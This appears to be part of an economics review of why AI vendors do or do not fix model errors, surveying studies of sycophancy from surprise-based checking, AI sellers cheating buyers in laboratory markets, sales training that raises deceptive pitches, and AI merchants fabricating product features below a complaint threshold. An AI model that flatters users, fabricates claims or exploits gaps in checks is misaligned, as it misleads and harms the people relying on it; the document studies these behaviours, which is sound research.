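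The extension is still too simple in two ways. Customers seldom leave after one error, so q is really the share of errors that make a customer leave. A developer who notices every crash but has a one-in-fifty chance of cancelling after each affects the vendor the same way as one who notices 2% of crashes and always cancels. The theory also assumes that customers can work out how much checking a given price supports, which law firms comparing vendors' marketing claims could not do.

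Customers might catch a larger share of errors by asking a second AI to check the first. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) argues that this will work less well as models improve. It cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, pairs of models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors. If progress removes random mistakes first, the checker will share a growing proportion of those that remain. Compilers and formal proofs don't rely on another model's judgement, so they avoid this problem and give coding a further advantage. Bauer runs a compliance firm and did not estimate the size of the effect from market data.

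### How checking can lead to flattery

Users' checks can also change what a vendor wants its model to say. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) studies a company that advertises its model's high scores on tasks such as graduate mathematics. A user asks about something else and doesn't know whether the model is as reliable there. The company wants the answer to make the model look as reliable as advertised.

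Suppose a homeowner expects rewiring a house to cost $3,000. A model with weak evidence should stay fairly close to that guess, while a model with strong evidence should follow the evidence, even if it points to $6,000. Reliable models therefore give estimates further from users' guesses on average, and a less reliable model can imitate them by exaggerating how much its estimate differs from the user's.

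In the paper's example, a model as good as advertised would give 97% of the weight to its own evidence and 3% to the user's belief. The actual model should give its evidence only 30%. If users are equally likely to check any answer, the company's best policy is to multiply the gap between the model's honest estimate and the user's belief by a fixed factor. The table applies this to a model whose honest estimate for the rewiring is $4,000. The factors for no checks and for checking every answer are calculated from the paper's formulas.

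| Share of answers checked | Factor | Reported estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.80 | $4,800 |
| A quarter | 1.19 | $4,190 |
| All | 1.06 | $4,060 |

More checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. A slight exaggeration makes the answer look a little bolder, and the added damage from a check grows with the square of the exaggeration, so exaggerating by a few dollars costs the company almost nothing.

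Many people check an answer only if it surprises them, as doctors do with strange errors in AI-drafted notes. Unsurprising answers therefore get fewer checks, which gives the company a reason to keep its model's answers close to what the user believes. Any check tends to hurt a model that is worse than advertised, because even its honest answers are further from the truth.

Cheng and Reshidi calculate the best policy when the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer to 25% for a very surprising one. Under that policy, the model flatters in about 85% of cases, for example by reporting $3,800 instead of $4,000, and exaggerates in the rest. The company gets no direct reward for agreement, so removing such rewards from training would not remove the incentive to flatter.

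They also prove that no pattern of checking makes truthful reporting the company's best policy. That result rests on several assumptions:

- The company cares only about looking reliable and pays nothing for an error itself.
- It fixes its reporting policy in advance, and users know the policy and draw the right conclusions from it.
- A check always reveals the truth.
- The answer is an estimate on a continuous scale, with normally distributed errors.

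The last assumption matters for ordinary chat. In earlier work, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro modeled a source that reports which of two possibilities is true. They showed that agreeing with the audience can itself make the source look reliable. A vendor answering yes-or-no questions might therefore tell users what they already believe, even if users checked every answer equally.

Checking surprising answers more often isn't always sensible, because if models report truthfully, a surprising answer is more likely to come from a more reliable model. Cheng and Reshidi show that the extra checking is rational only if the stakes rise fast enough with how surprising the answer is. This could happen in a workplace that blames people for an error only when it led them to depart from usual practice.

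Researchers could test the theory by asking a model for the same estimate with and without a stated belief, while varying which answers users check. If flattery comes only from training on people's preferences, which answers users check should make no difference. If Cheng and Reshidi are right, a company that optimises its model for users who check evenly should end up with one that exaggerates. Under their theory, flattery should also fade on topics where the model is nearly as good as advertised and on topics where it knows almost nothing.

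The existing evidence doesn't settle why the markets differ. Cheng and Reshidi cite a finding that models adopt a self-declared expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. Their theory allows for such differences, but models may just be less confident in their answers about law. Conlon and Schwardmann found no rise in sycophancy since 2024, although advertised scores have risen a lot. A higher advertised standard alone should eventually increase flattery, but the models also became more reliable on other topics, which could have offset that increase.

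Users may partly correct for flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning after a chat than less frequent users did, which is consistent with having learned to discount the AI's agreement. Many of the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues believed that vendors had deliberately made chatbots agreeable to keep people engaged. If users discount praise from every chatbot, a vendor that stops flattering has a problem, because users will mistake its chatbot's honest praise for faint praise until they learn to take it at face value.

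### Experiments with AI sellers

Experiments can show how AI systems behave when deceiving buyers is profitable. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a standard laboratory version of a credence-goods market. Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be small or big, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

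Erlei compared three sets of rules. The first placed no restrictions on sellers. Under verifiability, buyers could see which treatment they had received, so sellers couldn't charge for the other one. Under liability, sellers had to solve the problem. The AI seller was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to maximise the seller's earnings. In the table, efficiency is the market's total income as a share of the highest possible total.

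| Rule | Efficiency with human sellers | Efficiency with AI sellers | Four buyers' total earnings with AI sellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.61 | 0.37 | 3.58 |
| Verifiability | 0.65 | 0.39 | 5.17 |
| Liability | 0.84 | 0.84 | 7.61 |

Without liability, AI sellers gave every buyer the cheap treatment. Four buyers who bought nothing would have earned 6.4, more than they earned from AI sellers under either of the first two rules. Human sellers had the same incentive to cheat, but only about 30% intended to cheat at least one buyer. Verifiability made little difference with either kind of seller.

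Liability worked as well with AI sellers as with human ones, but the experiment enforced it perfectly. Outside the laboratory, a customer has to prove that the product failed. Bauer points out that when some failures can't be proved, a contract must promise more than the loss to compensate the customer in full. If the customer can prove half the failures, the payment has to be twice the loss, but American courts generally enforce agreed damages only when they are close to the actual loss.

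Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. When buyers could see the goal, sellers whose AI aimed for the highest total earnings attracted more business than self-interested sellers, and efficiency rose sharply. The gains disappeared when the goals were hidden. Buyers could rely on the disclosure because the experimenter guaranteed it, but nobody guarantees that a vendor trains its model on the principles it publishes.

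In these markets each buyer chose only once, so sellers had no future business to protect. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran similar markets for 16 rounds with GPT-5.1 as both buyer and seller. Buyers learned their earnings after each round, and in some markets they could recognise a seller who had treated them badly. In markets without verifiability or liability, sellers told to maximise their own earnings still planned to give the cheap treatment for nearly every big problem.

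Being able to recognise sellers made these buyers worse off. The four together earned $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with $160 when sellers were anonymous and $102 if they had all stayed out. When sellers had no stated goal, recognition helped, raising the buyers' earnings from $103 to $184. The AI buyers chose mainly by price and kept returning to sellers who had cheated them. Iyidogan and Ozkes' theory depends on customers leaving after an error, but these buyers often stayed, even when the loss was plain.

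El and Zou (2025) report in *Moloch's Bargain* that a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. They trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, to write sales pitches that would appeal to simulated customers. One training method used only the winning pitches, and the other also taught the model to predict the customers' comments.

| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
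| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, untrained | — | 2.28% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | — | 0.91% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |

The headline figures of 6.3% and 14.0% come from different training methods. After training on winning pitches, Llama's margin above an even split was 6.3%, and misrepresentation rose 5.7%. With the other method, the share of misleading pitches rose 14.0%, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per 1,000. Qwen became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales. These results show that training for sales can increase deception, but not that the deception produced the sales.

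El and Zou's simulated customers never received the product. One trained model's output described a watch case as "silicone" although the product description didn't mention the material, and no customer could return the case or write a bad review. The experiment therefore tests a market in which customers notice none of the errors.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, added a penalty for complaints. Their AI merchants wrote listings for real products in a simulated marketplace, and invented product features in 63% to 80% of cases despite an instruction to be honest. The marketplace couldn't check the claims, so it relied only on complaints, some of them from buyers who had not been misled. When complaints rose above a threshold, it lowered the merchant's star rating, which reduced the merchant's sales.

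The penalty alone reduced dishonest merchants' sales but barely changed what merchants wrote. Fabrication fell substantially only when the researchers also responded to a drop in a merchant's rating by inserting a note telling it to reconsider what might have caused the drop. A persistent version of the note reduced fabrication by about 60 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A generic note inserted at the same moments had almost no effect.

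The method also depends on misled buyers complaining more than satisfied ones. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how much a calculating merchant can invent without a penalty:

unpunished fabrication = margin × mistaken complaint rate ÷ (misled complaint rate − mistaken complaint rate)

The margin is how far the threshold lies above the normal rate of mistaken complaints. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and the margin is 50%, which puts the threshold at 7.5%. If 30% of misled buyers complain, the merchant can invent 10% of its added claims without exceeding the threshold. If only 10% complain, it can invent half of them, and if 7.5% complain, it can invent all of them. The problem may be worse for chat assistants. Users tend to enjoy flattery and resent correction, so honest answers could attract more complaints than false ones.

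El and Zou's simulation predicted human choices well in one respect. Among people, 56.2% preferred pitches from the Llama model trained on comments to those from the untrained model, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. But these people didn't receive the products either.

The experiments apply best to businesses that let an AI agent sell or advise on their behalf, such as a shop with a customer-service agent. They are weaker evidence about AI vendors, whose managers decide how accurate to make a product and worry about lawsuits, staff and reputation. Findings about particular models will also date quickly, and Erlei's seller and El and Zou's models are already several generations old. In the markets with human buyers, Erlei also explicitly told the AI to be selfish.

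### Where the theories fit the cases

The share of errors that users notice explains fairly well why AI-written code almost always compiles but often has security flaws, and why legal databases flag invented citations while misreadings of cases remain common. It also fits OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, whose flattery was obvious.

Medicine fits Iyidogan and Ozkes' original prediction poorly. Ontario approved 20 note-writing products despite their mistakes. In their theory, the customer who pays for a product also suffers from its errors. In Ontario, a purchasing agency chose the vendors, doctors used the products, and patients bore much of the risk. High stakes encourage buyers to check a product for errors only if the buyers share the risk.

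The theory that customers leave after false answers fits companion apps poorly for a different reason. Replika's and GPT-4o's users protested because a character had changed or disappeared, and the theory explains little about customers who leave after losing a fiction they enjoyed.

Search is the clearest exception, because Google's summaries became more accurate although readers put little pressure on the company. One case in Iyidogan and Ozkes' paper offers a partial explanation. Vendors who expect no repeat business do no checking, but they still compete on the underlying model's error rate because the theory assumes everyone knows it. Google similarly moved to a better model while the links readers would use for checking got worse. But few people choose a search engine by its model's test scores, so the pressure to improve the model probably came from somewhere else.

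OpenAI replaced o4-mini with a model that abstained far more often, which also doesn't fit this explanation. Users see every refusal but miss many errors, so a vendor that cared only about the failures users notice would have been reluctant to make that change.

A more optimistic theory assumes that users consult several vendors. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models from competing drug companies. Each model favours its maker's drug, but if every relevant company takes part, the biases cancel out and the doctor can do as well as with one perfectly honest adviser. The theory requires that some mixture of the vendors' goals come close to what the user wants.

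That condition may hold for rival drugs. It looks doubtful for sycophancy, because all 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned, on average, towards the user's view. Someone who asks three of them about a family quarrel may get three answers biased towards their own view. The condition is more plausible for coding, where a developer can run each tool's code and keep the version that works.

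### Other reasons for products to improve

Google's summaries may have become more accurate simply because models became more capable. Greater capability explains less well why OpenAI's newer model abstained more often, because that model did not get more questions right.

Companies may also fix mistakes to protect their brands. If people screenshot and share an embarrassing answer, a famous company can lose more than one user's subscription. This motive could also explain why OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. But Google has one of the best-known brands in the world, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in most of Gray Swan's test runs. Whether a company acts to protect its brand seems to depend on whether the public is likely to hear about the problem.

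Spillover from business customers to consumer products fits the search results best. Vendors often sell the same model, or close variants of it, to programmers, companies and the public. Suppose a change in training costs $20 million and removes some errors everywhere. Business customers notice the improvement and spend $30 million more, while consumers barely notice it and spend only $1 million more. The vendor makes the change for its business customers, and consumers benefit without having demanded it. Zhang, Li and Bao make a similar point about experts and beginners who use the same model.

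Improvements in the shared model spill over to the other products that use it. But if a checking step costs money for every answer, the vendor can add it to the business product and leave it out of the free one. The vendor can also give the two products different standing instructions and reasoning times. If so, we would expect consumer products to become more knowledgeable while their answers still get little checking, as happened with Google's summaries.

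Business customers' priorities also limit how much everyone else benefits. A company that buys coding agents cares whether they delete files or report a broken fix as finished, but has little reason to care how a chatbot responds to someone thinking of leaving their spouse. Conversely, if a vendor trains a model shared by both groups on consumers' thumbs-up ratings, its business customers may get a more flattering model.

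Recent results are consistent with this limit. Newer agents from Anthropic and Google cheat far less than some of their predecessors, which matters to businesses that use them, while sycophancy in everyday advice shows no significant trend since 2024. But the two measures cover different models and periods, and cheating may just be easier to train away than sycophancy. A better test would follow successive versions of one vendor's model on work that businesses pay for and on personal questions that only consumers ask. Honesty should improve on both if general capability is responsible, but lag on the personal questions if business customers are.
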